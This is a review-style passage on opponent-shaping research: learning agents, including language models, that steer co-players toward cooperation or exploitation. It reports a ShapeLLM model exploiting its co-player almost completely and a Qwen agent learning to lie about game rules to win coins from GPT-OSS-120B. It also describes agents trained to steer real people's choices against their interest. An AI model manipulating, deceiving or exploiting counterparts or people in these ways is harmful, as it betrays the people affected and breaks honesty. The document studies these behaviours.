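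COALA-PG agents that trained against naive learners got them to do more of the cleaning and to zap less. Meulemans and colleagues describe this as exploitation, but the naive learners earned more than they did with agents trained using baseline rules, including M-FOS. The river was cleaner, there were more apples for both, and the cleaning was split more evenly than with the baseline agents.

The experiment shows that a naive learner is better off with a competent shaper than with an incompetent one. The published results don't include the earnings of two naive learners playing together, so they don't show whether shaping benefits the learner compared with having no shaper.

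In a mixed population, the COALA-PG agents split the cleaning more fairly than the baseline agents did. They also zapped each other less than COALA-PG agents and naive learners had in the first experiment.

### Cooperation from ordinary reinforcement learning

COALA-PG still requires someone to build a population with two classes of agent, one that learns quickly and one that learns slowly while watching the other. Weis and colleagues removed this division. Their agents play single games of 100 rounds, and each updates its network to raise its own reward within those games, without optimizing over the course of its co-player's training. They are therefore naive learners by the definition used so far.

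The training opponents are different. Each agent plays half of its games against another learning agent and half against a fixed strategy with five randomly chosen cooperation probabilities. The agent doesn't know which type of opponent it is facing. To score well against thousands of different strategies, it has to infer from the first few rounds what it is facing and change its play accordingly. Its weights stay the same during a game, so it adapts only by using the record of moves that the network reads, which is called in-context learning.

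This makes each agent learn at two speeds. Within a game, it shifts towards whatever earns the most reward against its co-player, as a naive learner does over many games, so others can extort it. Its weights change between games, and over many games it can learn to extort others.

Weis and colleagues tried two training algorithms. One is advantage actor-critic (A2C), a standard method. The other, which they introduced, is predictive policy improvement (PPI). A PPI agent trains a network to predict how games unfold, including its own moves. Before each move it simulates 15 rounds ahead and leans towards the option with the better simulated outcome. With both algorithms, agents in the mixed population learned to cooperate with each other. To check that extortion was the route, Weis and colleagues then took the process apart:

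1. They trained an agent against random fixed strategies only. When it later met particular strategies, it found the best reply to each of them within a single game.
2. They froze that agent and trained a new one against it alone. The new agent learned to extort it, taking the larger share of the gains.
3. They took two of these extortioners and trained them against each other. With PPI, both cooperated more as each game went on, and more again from one round of training to the next.
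4. They returned to the full mixed population and looked at agents partway through training. The agents opened their games by trying to extort each other, and both then cooperated more as the game progressed.

The first step produces a capable agent, and the second shows that its ability to adapt makes it exploitable. An opponent can teach it to accept bad terms, which would be impossible if it played the same way whatever happened.

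The evidence is stronger for PPI than for A2C. In the third step, A2C extortioners moved towards cooperation at first, but in some runs they fell back into mutual defection. The two also differed in how they extorted in the second step. The A2C extortioner earned about 1.25 per round, more than the 1 it would have earned from mutual cooperation. Weis and colleagues take its irregular play to suggest that it had found a complicated way to confuse its particular victim. The PPI extortioner earned about 0.9, which was more than its victim earned but less than it would have earned from mutual cooperation.

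Weis and colleagues also prove that PPI training has stable end points under standard assumptions. The proof doesn't show that these end points are cooperative, so the evidence for cooperation comes from the experiments.

### Two changes that bring defection back

When Weis and colleagues removed the fixed strategies and trained the agents only against each other, the agents ended in mutual defection. Without varied co-players, an agent has no reason to learn to adapt within a game. If it doesn't adapt, nobody can gain by trying to extort it, and the first pressure away from defection never appears. For PPI, the researchers also changed the initial training data from games between random strategies to random moves, so the PPI result doesn't separate the effect of varied co-players during training from the effect of varied examples before it.

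In the other test, the agents kept their varied co-players but learned at the start of each game whom they were facing. They received the exact probabilities of a fixed strategy, or a row of zeros if the co-player was another learning agent. These agents also ended in mutual defection.

Better information ruins cooperation here for two reasons. An agent that has its co-player's probabilities can work out the best reply before the first move, so it doesn't need to learn from the moves themselves. The label also in effect splits training into two separate problems, and the one marked with zeros is the population of learners alone, which ends in defection anyway. Without the label, an agent cannot tell at first whether it is playing a fixed strategy or another learner, so the habit of adapting that it picks up against fixed strategies carries over to its games with other learners.

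*The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation* (2026) reports a similar effect in agents that choose their partners. Mutual cooperation became common only when agents did not know who their co-players were. The explanation is that when identities are known, a defector can profit by learning to defect against one particular agent, while a cooperator has to learn to protect itself against many. Two unrelated mechanisms therefore produce a similar effect, though both results come from small simulated populations.

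### Cooperation between equals

Weis and colleagues conclude that ordinary training among many agents might make large language models cooperative without any special method, because these models already learn in context and train on varied material. The experiments support only the narrower claim that agents learn to cooperate with co-players that can shape them in return.

The agents trained in the mixed population became cooperative with each other, but they did not become fair in general. Partway through training, an agent that had identified its co-player as a fixed strategy unlike tit-for-tat mostly defected against it. If a strategy reacts only to the other player's last move, and its two probabilities of cooperating are picked at random, cooperation is the best reply only one time in eight. Against a co-player that always cooperates, the best reply is to defect every time, which leaves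 that co-player with −1 per round, less than it would get from mutual defection. Any competent reward-maximiser would do this, so it isn't a product of shaping.

Naive learners can respond to shaping but cannot shape back. Meulemans and colleagues say that their COALA-PG agents extort naive learners and cooperate with each other, but their plots show these behaviours in separate agents, one trained only against naive learners and the other in the mixed population. Lee and colleagues' shaper, DUOS, did both in a single agent. This is only weak evidence that mutual extortion produces cooperation, because when two copies trained together, they credited each copy with the average of both scores, which rewards cooperation directly.

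Whether naive learners benefit from the presence of shapers seems to depend on how much the shapers remember. The five-number strategies remember only the last round, so they cannot tell a shaper from a naive learner. After mixed training they cooperated fully with each other, which requires them to keep cooperating after both players have cooperated. They must then do the same with a naive learner that has learned to cooperate every time, and the two split the gains equally. The only departure from tit-for-tat that Meulemans and colleagues report teaches naive learners faster. A network that reads the whole history can recognise which kind of co-player it faces and treat each differently, so it is less bound to give naive learners the terms it has learned to give shapers.

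LOLA agents model their co-players' learning, but they may still be unable to shape a COALA-PG agent back. Meulemans and colleagues expect a COALA-PG agent to extort them as it does naive learners, because LOLA agents update just as quickly. The COALA-PG agent would observe a LOLA agent's whole learning process many times, while the LOLA agent would never observe the COALA-PG agent changing. They did not run this experiment because they considered it unfair to LOLA. They did train COALA-PG agents against M-FOS agents, which learn at the same slow pace, and the two sides earned 0.850 and 0.853 per round, close to full cooperation. The M-FOS agents had defected when playing each other.

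Equal power when they meet isn't enough to make two extortioners cooperate either. In Lee and colleagues' tournament, M-FOS and SHAPER had each trained only against naive learners before they met. In the prisoner's dilemma they averaged 1.42 and 1.35 per round, where mutual defection gives 1 and mutual cooperation gives 3. In Chicken, where a crash gives each player 0, they averaged 0.06 and 0.26. Two extortioners that have never trained together keep trying to extort each other. They learn to cooperate through weight updates, over many games in which each loses reward because the other resists.

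A deployed language model is in a different position on both counts. It is often told whether it is dealing with a customer or another company's agent, so it has from the start the kind of label that led to defection in the experiments of Weis and colleagues. The people it talks to can penalize it during training only if their refusals lower its reward. Experiments on human players have measured whether people refuse unfair terms often enough for that to matter.

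## ShapeLLM: a language model that shapes another language model

All the shapers described so far were small networks built to play games. In October 2025, Garcia Segura and colleagues published the first study of opponent shaping between language models, and the paper appeared at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations. Their method, ShapeLLM, builds on M-FOS and SHAPER. Language models use transformers, which lack the recurrent memory that SHAPER relies on, so ShapeLLM puts a record of past games in the model's prompt instead.

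### Two copies of one small model

Both players are copies of gemma-2-2b-it, a small Google model from 2024 with about two billion parameters. The prompt labels the two possible moves with letters, lists the points each player gets for every combination, and includes an instruction to reply with one letter. It doesn't mention cooperation or defection. A model that replies with anything other than one of the two letters loses points, and the round doesn't appear in either player's history.

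Training consists of 200 to 300 trials. Each trial is a sequence of five episodes, an episode being one game of 20 rounds, and five such sequences run in parallel. The two players differ in what they see and when they learn:

- The naive learner sees only the moves from the previous round. After every episode, it updates its weights with PPO to raise its reward per episode.
- The shaper also sees a running count of how often each combination of moves has occurred, and the count carries over from one episode to the next. It updates only after the whole trial, to raise its total reward over all five episodes.

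Unlike M-FOS in the prisoner's dilemma, the shaper can't see the co-player's weights or probabilities, so it has to use the count to judge how the co-player is changing.

M-FOS trained its shaper against a new learner in each run, but Garcia Segura and colleagues set up each pair of models once, trained them together, and then tested the same pair over 100 games. Their results show that a shaper can steer the learner it trained with, but not whether it could steer a new one after training.

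### Exploitation in three games

The table gives average points per round after training, with two naive learners as the no-shaper baseline.

| Game | Two naive learners | Shaper | Its co-player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00, 1.00 | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | −0.03, 0.03 | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00, 2.00 | 2.98 | 1.01 |

In this version of the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation earns each player 3 points and mutual defection earns each 1. A lone defector gets 4 and the other player gets nothing. The players' scores differ only in rounds where one defects alone, and the difference is then 4 points. An average gap of 3.86 therefore means the shaper defected against a cooperating co-player in at least 96% of rounds.

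This is the severe form of exploitation, and it goes well beyond extortion. With these payoffs, a fixed extortioner has to reciprocate more than a third of its co-player's cooperative moves, which limits it to about 3.67 points per round. The shaper reciprocated almost none. Its co-player could have earned about 1 point per round by always defecting, but it kept cooperating and earned a tenth of that.

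Garcia Segura and colleagues don't test why the co-player fails to escape, but a likely reason is that it has almost stopped defecting. PPO learns only from moves the model makes, and a model that cooperates 99 times in 100 produces about one defection per update, which is very little evidence that defecting earns a higher reward. One of their robustness checks fits this explanation. When they listed the two moves in reverse order, both models started out cooperating almost every time, and in some runs neither changed, although either could have gained by defecting. The researchers had to add a bonus for varied play early in training to get the models to change. If this explanation is right, a co-player that kept experimenting would be harder to exploit as thoroughly.

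The harm looks much worse than what M-FOS did to its naive learner, but the two scores cover different periods. ShapeLLM pushed its co-player nine tenths of the way from the co-player's baseline to the lowest possible payoff, measured at the end of training. M-FOS pushed its learner about a sixth of the way, averaged over the learner's whole course of learning.

In matching pennies, the shaper won 99.5% of rounds. The players move simultaneously, so the shaper could win that often only because its co-player had become almost perfectly predictable. Gemma seems prone to this, since even two naive learners settled into predictable play at the usual learning rate. Garcia Segura and colleagues had to cut the rate tenfold for this game to get a sensible baseline.

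Chicken is a milder case. If one driver goes straight and the other swerves, the first gets 3 points and the second gets 1. If both swerve, each gets 2, and if both go straight, they crash and each gets −5. Each pair of naive learners ended up with one going straight and one swerving, so the baseline of 2.00 is an average over runs that favoured one player or the other. The shaper stopped swerving early in training, and its co-player ended up swerving in every run. The co-player scored less than it would have on average without a shaper, but swerving was its best response to an opponent that went straight.

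### Three phases, and co-players that start out cooperative

The shaper's play in the prisoner's dilemma went through three phases. In the first, it cooperated often and then cut its cooperation sharply. In the second, it held its cooperation at a steady level that kept the co-player cooperating. In the third, it slowly reduced its remaining cooperation until it was taking nearly all of the payoff.

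M-FOS won trust and then betrayed it within a single run, but ShapeLLM's phases stretch over the whole of training, while the shaper's own weights are still changing. The same curve could therefore appear without any plan to win trust and betray it, if each update just removed as much cooperation as the co-player would tolerate.

To find out whether some co-players resist shaping better than others, Garcia Segura and colleagues varied how cooperative the naive learner was at the start by changing which letters stood for cooperation and defection. They searched all 325 pairs of capital letters for ones that gave roughly the starting cooperation rates they wanted. The untrained model cooperated about three quarters of the time on average when H stood for cooperation and K for defection, but only about a third of the time or less with I and X.

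| Target for initial cooperation | Shaper's reward | Co-player's reward |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 3.99 | 0.01 |
| 50% | 3.95 | 0.04 |
| 25% | 3.98 | 0.07 |

Co-players that were more cooperative at first ended up earning less. The shaper also withdrew its cooperation from them sooner and to a greater extent. The order was the same in Chicken, where co-players earned 1.00, 1.01 and 1.05, from most to least cooperative. Garcia Segura and colleagues conclude that the shaper has to encourage a co-player inclined to defect for longer before it can exploit that co-player.

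That is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. The differences in the prisoner's dilemma are within the margins of error. The researchers also tuned the shaper's training separately for each co-player. The PPO setting that limits how far an update moves the policy was 0.2 against the most cooperative co-player and 0.0001 against the least cooperative, which could by itself make the second shaper change more slowly. The evidence is stronger that the co-player's initial behavior hardly mattered. A co-player that began by mostly defecting still lost more than nine tenths of what it would have earned without a shaper.

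### Is it the shaping or the extra information?

The shaper sees a running count of the moves so far in the current episode and its co-player doesn't, so the shaper's advantage might come from the count alone. Garcia Segura and colleagues tested this by giving this count to one of two naive learners. Both players still earned 1.00 in the prisoner's dilemma and stayed close to zero in matching pennies.

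In chicken, the better-informed learner seemed to benefit, scoring 2.60 points to its co-player's 1.38. The researchers traced this to the letters they had used for the moves, which made the informed player likely to go straight and the other likely to swerve before any training. When they gave the other player different letters, the result reversed, and the informed learner got 1.00 to its co-player's 3.00. A shaper facing a co-player with the new letters still earned 2.99.

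The control shows that a count within one episode isn't enough. According to a summary of the conference version, Garcia Segura and colleagues also found that shaping failed in the prisoner's dilemma when they removed the information from earlier episodes. Together, these checks suggest that the shaper uses how its co-player changes over time.

The shaper's slower learning is another possible explanation for these results. In the prisoner's dilemma and chicken, the shaper updated a fifth as often as its co-player and with a tenth of the learning rate. In chicken, a player might win just by learning slowly, because whoever adjusts faster gives way first. Comparing the shaper with a slow learner rewarded for each episode separately would have helped test this. Slowness is a less convincing explanation for the prisoner's dilemma, where the co-player had to be drawn into cooperating against its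 immediate interest.

The shaper also exploited its co-player when the wording changed. With the payoffs laid out as a table, the shaper earned 3.50 in the prisoner's dilemma and its co-player earned 0.53, a less extreme result but still well below the baseline for the co-player. With the moves in reverse order and the bonus for varied play, the shaper earned 3.99 and its co-player 0.02.

### Changing what the shaper is paid for

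Garcia Segura and colleagues then used the same method to produce cooperation. In the stag hunt, two players each choose to hunt stag or hare. If both hunt stag, they get 4 points each, and if both hunt hare, they get 1 each. If they choose differently, the hare hunter gets 3 and the stag hunter gets nothing. Hunting stag together is best for both, but each risks getting nothing if the other hunts hare. Naive learners averaged 1.30 points, with nine out of ten pairs settling on hare. With a shaper, every pair settled on stag and both players earned 3.96.

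The stag hunt involves no conflict once the two players coordinate, so a purely selfish shaper benefits from leading its co-player to the better outcome. The prisoner's dilemma is a harder test. For this game, the researchers raised the shaper's payoff for mutual cooperation from 3 points to 6, which made mutual cooperation the shaper's best outcome. The co-player's payoffs did not change, so it could still gain by defecting against a cooperator.

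| Shaper's payoff for mutual cooperation | Two naive learners | Shaper and naive learner |
|---|---|---|
| 3 (standard) | 1.00, 1.00 | 3.96, 0.10 |
| 6 (changed) | 1.00, 1.00 | 5.88, 2.86 |

Only the combination of shaping and the changed payoff brought the co-player close to the 3 points of full cooperation. Two naive learners still ended in mutual defection under the changed payoff, and shaping led to exploitation under the standard payoffs.

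The most informative comparison in the study is between the two shaping experiments, which use the same model, algorithm and kind of co-player but different rewards. When the reward changes, the co-player's score goes from 0.10 to 2.86. The ability to steer another model's learning therefore doesn't favour exploitation or cooperation by itself. The researchers also adjusted some training settings, and the new payoff appeared in the shaper's prompt, but neither seems likely to account for a difference this large.

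The second shaper is still selfish, and its co-player does well only because the outcome that earns the shaper the most points happens to be good for both. The bonus has to be large enough to outweigh the 4 points the shaper would get by defecting against a cooperator. Garcia Segura and colleagues tried only one bonus size, and a designer who already knew which outcome was desirable had to choose where to add the bonus.

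### Rewarding the shaper for the total

An alternative is to reward the shaper with the sum of both players' points, which requires no judgement about particular outcomes. Garcia Segura and colleagues say in a footnote that they considered this, and that it shifted the equilibrium to one where the shaper cooperates and the co-player defects.

This follows from the payoffs. When the shaper cooperates, it loses 1 point and the co-player gains 3, so their combined score rises by 2 whatever the co-player does. The co-player still gains 1 point by defecting. If each makes the choice that maximizes its reward in a single round, the shaper gets 0 points and the co-player gets 4, so the co-player now exploits the shaper.

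A shaper that looked further ahead could do better. Answering a defection with a defection would lower the sum from 4 to 2 in that round, but if it taught the co-player to cooperate, the sum would rise to 6 in every later round. M-FOS agents rewarded for the average of both scores, which ranks outcomes the same way, did lead naive learners to full cooperation. So a shared reward can work, but the agent has to learn to defect against a defector even though this lowers its immediate reward. This is easier to learn under the 6-point bonus, because a shaper gets nothing for cooperating with a defector.

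### One small model and one-letter replies

ShapeLLM's shaper can influence its co-player only by choosing between two letters, so it cannot promise, threaten or lie. The study shows that one language model can exploit another without conversing with it. Garcia Segura and colleagues say that conversation might strengthen shaping, weaken it or change its character, and they leave that to later work. They also never paired two shapers or trained one in a mixed population, so the study doesn't test whether language models that can shape each other learn to reciprocate.

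The co-player is also unusual in that it updates its weights every 20 rounds on data from the shaper. Few deployed models learn from their counterparts that quickly. The danger is more direct for models that keep training on their own interactions, but continual training may not be necessary. Weis and colleagues found that agents with fixed weights can also be extorted, though those agents were small sequence models rather than language models.

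The main experiments used a single model, much weaker than those that companies now deploy as agents. The summary of the conference version mentions a successful check on the even smaller Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. It is unknown whether larger models would be better shapers or harder to shape. *Beyond Successful Play* (2026) offers some indirect evidence from a game between a seeker and a hider, in which language models played against a program that models how the other player learns. The 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 scored −4.9 as seeker and −11.1 as hider, while the 72-billion-parameter version did worse, scoring −13.0 and −16.1. The program was not trained to shape anyone, but the result does not support the hope that size alone protects a model from a co-player that anticipates it.

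No work from 2026 seems to have extended ShapeLLM directly to large models or open conversation. As late as November 2026, Lee and colleagues tested DUOS only with small networks. The closest step towards language is *Foresight Optimization for Strategic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wang, 2026), which applies Foresight Policy Optimization to models of several sizes. The models play one cooperative and one competitive word game against copies of themselves, and the training accounts for how a player influences its counterpart. It improved their strategic reasoning, including in scenarios outside the training games. This result is relevant to whether such skills spread, but the training was meant to improve reasoning, and the study doesn't measure whether a model learns to exploit a counterpart that is also learning.

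Research that aimed for reciprocity from the start has gone further with language models. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) applies a different shaping method, Advantage Alignment, to several open-source models and includes a game that players cannot play well without talking to each other.

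## Advantage Alignment: language models trained to reciprocate

The best evidence that opponent shaping can teach reciprocity comes from Advantage Alignment. Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) introduced the method for small networks in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues used it to train language models that mostly cooperate with one another and retaliate against greedy co-players. By contrast, ShapeLLM's shaper had learned to take nearly everything in a similar game.

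Duque and colleagues derived how a shaper should respond to its co-player, and Advantage Alignment adds the result to the update rule as a term. Unlike M-FOS and ShapeLLM, it has no meta-learning outer loop.

### The added term

An action's advantage is how much more reward the agent can expect from it than from its average action in the same situation. An ordinary learner makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and actions with a negative advantage less likely. Advantage Alignment does the same, but it replaces the agent's own advantage in round t, Aₜ, with

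A*ₜ = Aₜ + βγ × (γAₜ₋₁ + γ²Aₜ₋₂ + …) × Bₜ

where Bₜ is the co-player's advantage in that round. The sum in brackets is a running score of how well the agent has done so far. The discount γ, a number slightly below 1, makes recent rounds count for more, and β sets the weight of the whole added term.

Suppose two players play two rounds of the prisoner's dilemma from the first section, where a player who cooperates loses 1 point and gives the other player 2, and each currently cooperates half the time. In the second round, the agent's cooperation has an advantage of −0.5 for the agent and +1 for the co-player, while its defection has +0.5 and −1. The agent's first-round advantage averages +1 if the co-player cooperated in that round and −1 if it defected. With β = 1 and γ = 0.9, the added term is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 in size, and its sign depends on the co-player's first-round move and the agent's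 second-round move.

| Co-player's first move | Agent's second move | Own advantage | Added term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Cooperate | −0.5 | +0.81 | +0.31 |
| Cooperate | Defect | +0.5 | −0.81 | −0.31 |
| Defect | Cooperate | −0.5 | −0.81 | −1.31 |
| Defect | Defect | +0.5 | +0.81 | +1.31 |

An ordinary learner uses only the agent's own advantage, so it would learn to defect whether the first round went well or badly. The added term teaches the agent to cooperate after a good first round and reinforces defection after a bad one, which amounts to tit-for-tat. The agents that Duque and colleagues trained on the iterated prisoner's dilemma ended up close to tit-for-tat.

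Duque and colleagues derive the term from self-interest, not concern for the co-player. They assume that the co-player tries to maximise its own reward and chooses an action more often the more that action is worth to it. If an earlier move by the co-player benefited the agent, the agent gains when that move becomes more frequent. The agent can encourage the move by treating the co-player well afterwards, which makes the move worth more to the co-player. They also prove, under a restrictive assumption about the co-player's policy, that LOLA's correction multiplies the two players' advantages in a similar way. Advantage Alignment needs no second-order derivatives, so it takes little enough compute to be used with language models.

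### Ordinary training makes language models greedy

Piche and colleagues built three two-player games, each ten rounds long. One is the iterated prisoner's dilemma. Each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. The prompt labels the moves A and B because the models' training data probably includes discussions of the prisoner's dilemma.

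In Split No-Comm, two players divide ten hats, ten books and ten balls. Each player values each kind of item at 1 or 10 points apiece, and both can see all the values. They propose at the same time how many of each kind to keep, and if they claim more than ten of any kind, they share those items in proportion to their claims. Both do best over time if each kind of item goes to whoever values it more.

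Trust-and-Split adds conversation. Each player privately receives rock, paper or scissors. Each of the ten coins is worth 10 points to the player with the winning hand and 1 point to the other. Before making their proposals, the players each send one message, in which they can tell the truth about their hand or bluff. Both then see the hands and proposals before the next round. Two players who trust each other can take turns collecting all ten coins.

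The researchers first trained small open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families with ordinary multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which each model plays a copy of itself and learns to raise its own score. Every model became greedy in every game. In the prisoner's dilemma, they all started with scores above the mutual defection level and gradually fell to it. In Trust-and-Split, they honestly told each other their hands but still claimed all the coins.

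So the models lost any cooperative habits they had picked up from human text and earlier training. Weis and colleagues saw the same in small agents that trained only against each other. They hope ordinary training can make language models cooperative, but it will need more than self-play to do that.

### How the aligned agents treat cooperators and greedy players

Piche and colleagues then used Advantage Alignment to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with about seven billion parameters. They ran the training eight times for each game. Each agent played about half of its games against its current self and the rest against stored earlier versions.

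In the prisoner's dilemma, the aligned agents cooperated with each other and with a program that always cooperates. Against a program that always defects, they lost the first round and then defected. The table gives average points per round in the other two games, with the first-named player's score first.

| Pairing | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|
| Two cooperators | about 127.5 each | 49.9 each |
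| Two greedy agents | 82.5 each | 27.5 each |
| Cooperator and greedy agent | 68.3, 141.7 | 17.5, 50.6 |
| Two aligned agents | 109.8 each | 41.6 each |
| Aligned agent and greedy agent | 82.0, 86.5 | 26.2, 30.0 |
| Aligned agent and cooperator | 134.0, 102.7 | 44.9, 37.1 |

The cooperators and greedy agents in Split No-Comm are fixed programs. In Trust-and-Split they are language models. The researchers trained the cooperators on the sum of both players' points and each greedy agent on its own points.

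The aligned agents lose very little to greedy ones. In Trust-and-Split, a greedy agent scores 50.6 points against a cooperator but only 30.0 against an aligned agent. That is less than the 41.6 points aligned agents score with each other.

The aligned agents do take more than an equal share from a co-player that always cooperates, but the averages exaggerate this. In both splitting games, two of the eight training runs failed and produced greedy agents. If those two scored the same as the greedy agents in the table, the other six and their cooperative co-players both averaged about 43 points in Trust-and-Split. In Split No-Comm, the same calculation gives about 131 points for the aligned agents and 114 for the cooperators, so some exploitation remains even in the successful runs. This exploitation is mild, since the cooperator gets less than the 127.5 points that fair cooperation would give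 but far more than the 68.3 it gets against a greedy agent.

A failure rate of one in four is a more serious problem for anyone hoping to rely on the method. Piche and colleagues trace the failures to a growing mismatch between the probabilities the model used when generating text and those used to update it. The added term is unlikely to correct a failing run because it is zero at any Nash equilibrium, including mutual defection, as Duque and colleagues proved. The method also failed on Olmo3 7B Instruct with the settings chosen for Qwen, and all three runs broke down into malformed text.

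### Agents trained to exploit a fixed co-player

A strategy that does well against fixed programs can still have a weakness that a determined opponent would find. To look for one, the researchers froze a model and used ordinary reinforcement learning to train a new Qwen agent to earn as much as possible against it in Trust-and-Split.

The first opponent was GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger open model from OpenAI, set to low reasoning effort. After about 50 training steps, the Qwen agent began to exploit it, sometimes by lying about the rules. When the agent held scissors against rock, it would claim that scissors beat rock and that it should therefore get the coins, and GPT-OSS-120B would accept. The larger model used its reasoning for arithmetic rather than for checking the claim. In a single run against GPT-5 nano, a small commercial model, the agent also began to exploit its opponent after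 about 150 steps.

This is closer to full manipulation than anything M-FOS did, because the target could have refused, but a false statement led it to agree. The behavior came from ordinary reinforcement learning against a fixed co-player, without any shaping, so avoiding opponent shaping does not prevent manipulation.

In an experiment with eight runs, the researchers replaced GPT-OSS-120B with a frozen aligned agent. The new agent training against it could not exploit it and learned to cooperate. The comparison is somewhat unfair to GPT-OSS-120B, which had no training on the game, while the aligned agent had played it many times. A frozen greedy agent would probably have been hard to exploit too. More impressively, the aligned agent taught a selfish learner to cooperate, which a greedy agent could not have done. It is still unclear how the aligned agent would perform against a stronger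 model or another shaper.

### What training has to know about the co-player

The added term contains the co-player's advantage, so training requires the co-player's rewards as well as the agent's. The trained agent plays without these rewards. Lee and colleagues note that Advantage Alignment needs information about the co-player at every policy update, so an agent that kept learning after deployment would still need it.

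Advantage Alignment has an edge over other methods because it uses information about what its co-player gains from each move. When Duque and colleagues tested small networks on a negotiation game, they made both players' values for the items public, because Advantage Alignment would otherwise have had an unfair edge over PPO. The essay *Opponent shaping as a model for manipulation and cooperation* calls this a hidden transparency assumption and adds that an agent with a better estimate of its co-player's advantage can shape more effectively at the same β. Such information could help a manipulator as much as a reciprocator, and a developer would have to estimate it when the co-player is a person.

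Morri, Abusitta and colleagues (2026) object that access to others' rewards "implicitly introduces additional cooperation into the setting". In *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation*, they train an agent using only its own rewards. The agent predicts how the co-player will respond to each move, and estimates what the outcome is worth to the co-player by applying its own values with the roles swapped. It uses these estimates to learn one policy that helps the co-player and another that hurts it. It plays the helpful policy until the co-player's moves fall too far short of what a cooperator would do, then switches to the hurtful one for a fixed number of steps.

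In the prisoner's dilemma, this agent and a selfish PPO learner together earned 5.99 of a possible 6 points per round, while two PPO learners together earned 2. Without the switch, the PPO learner exploited the agent, earning 3.7 to the agent's 0.7. So an agent can reciprocate without seeing its co-player's rewards, at least in simple games where both players face the same kind of choice. But Morri and colleagues wrote the rule for when to punish by hand, so even more of their agent's reciprocity comes from its designers.

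### Learned, or put in by design?

With β set to zero, Advantage Alignment becomes ordinary reinforcement learning. Piche and colleagues tried this while keeping the games against earlier versions of the agent, and every run became greedy. The average score fell from 2.96 to 1.0 in the prisoner's dilemma, from 111.4 to 83.5 in Split No-Comm and from 41.3 to 29.0 in Trust-and-Split. The added term is therefore necessary to prevent greedy play, and its signs nearly amount to a tit-for-tat rule, so in that sense the designers built in the reciprocity.

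The agents still had to learn what helping and retaliating mean in each game. For example, no formula specifies that a model should claim nearly all the coins when it has the winning hand and almost none when it doesn't. Even when the researchers told an untrained model to play tit-for-tat and explained what cooperation meant, it succeeded in the prisoner's dilemma but did not cooperate reliably in the other two games.

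The designers also have to choose β, which strongly affected behavior in Duque and colleagues' tests on Commons Harvest. In this game, seven agents, each run by a small neural network, pick apples that regrow only if other apples remain nearby. At β = 0.5, most runs produced agents that ate everything as fast as they could. At β = 1, each agent guarded a bush and zapped intruders. At β = 2, agents moved between bushes and left enough apples to regrow, which earned the group the most but left it vulnerable to greedy outsiders. The bush-guarding agents scored best in tests with such outsiders, so the most robust policy here was closer to defending territory than to sharing.

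Piche and colleagues also found that when β was too high, agents could increase the added term by making their own results worse. A bad history multiplied by harm to the co-player gives a positive number, so the term that rewards justified retaliation can also reward spite.

The method has also worked in a larger setting. In *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping*, Duque, Ciuca and colleagues (2026) applied it to a simulated economy where five companies decide how much to spend on limiting climate risk and three investors decide which companies to fund. They first had to make climate spending 70 times as effective to turn the simulation into a clear dilemma. Agents trained with the method ended with more total wealth than PPO agents, including PPO agents rewarded for everyone's total, and spread investment more evenly. The result adds little evidence about exploitation,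 because every agent was trained with the method and the companies all shared one set of weights.

To explain why it worked, they point to a bias in the agents' estimates of future reward. Early in training, these estimates lag behind the agents' improving play, so their results keep turning out better than expected. The running score then tends to be positive however the others behave, and for a while the added term works like a share in the others' rewards. Some of the cooperation in the investment game may therefore have come from this bias rather than from reciprocity. The bias cannot explain the language-model results, because Piche and colleagues calculated advantages by comparing games that began from the same random seed, which makes the advantages average zero within each group of games.

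All three Advantage Alignment studies trained their agents in self-play, against current or earlier copies of themselves. M-FOS learned to extort naive learners and to cooperate with copies of itself, so the choice of co-players might account for part of the difference between the two methods. Training an Advantage Alignment agent against naive learners would help settle this. If it still reciprocated, the reciprocation would be mostly due to the added term.

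## Agents trained on simulated people and tested on real ones

The shapers described so far played only against other programs. Training one directly on people would be impractical because it takes so many co-players. M-FOS, for example, needed about four million. Researchers who want an agent to influence people therefore usually train it on simulated people and then test it on real ones.

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, trained agents on simulated people to steer real people's choices, mostly towards ends that didn't benefit them. Balaguer, Köster and colleagues (2022), in *The Good Shepherd*, trained an agent whose reward was the participants' earnings.

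### A network that stands in for a person

Dezfouli and colleagues used the same three stages for three different tasks:

1. People do the task with nobody steering them. A small recurrent network learns to predict each person's next action from what that person has done and seen so far. The researchers then freeze its weights.
2. A reinforcement learning agent practises on this network. It controls what the simulated person sees or earns on each trial, and it trains to maximise its own total reward over the whole task.
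3. New people do the task with the trained agent in control. The network tracks each person's actions, and the agent usually reads the network's internal state before it makes its next move.

The simulated person's weights are frozen, but it still learns during the task because every reward changes its internal state, which shifts its choices. Weis and colleagues' agents adapt within a game in much the same way. The steering agent is therefore a shaper, with one run of the task as its inner loop.

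Unlike M-FOS, the agent cannot read its co-player's exact probabilities, but the network estimates them. A developer needs only records of ordinary behaviour to fit the network, and these often exist already, so they could train a steering agent without experimenting on anyone.

### Hiding half of the rewards

In the first experiment, 157 people recruited online each made 100 choices between two squares. A smiley face meant that the choice had earned them a cent, and a sad face meant it hadn't. The agent's objective was to get people to pick one square, the target, as often as possible. It had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square, so it could not reward only the target.

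People still picked the target 70% of the time, against the 50% expected without steering.

The agent assigned rewards before each choice, and people saw the result only for the square they picked. A reward on the other square counted towards that square's 25 even if nobody saw it. When Dezfouli and colleagues ran the agent against simulated people, it typically began by rewarding the target several times in a row. Once the simulated person was reliably picking the target, the agent used up the other square's rewards on trials where that square was unlikely to be picked. Meanwhile, it rewarded the target only some of the time, which saved rewards for later, and did so more often if the simulated person began picking the other square.

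The agent also adapted to individual habits. Some simulated people tended to go back to the target right after trying the other square and getting nothing. The agent waited for such a failed try, then put a reward on the other square for the next trial.

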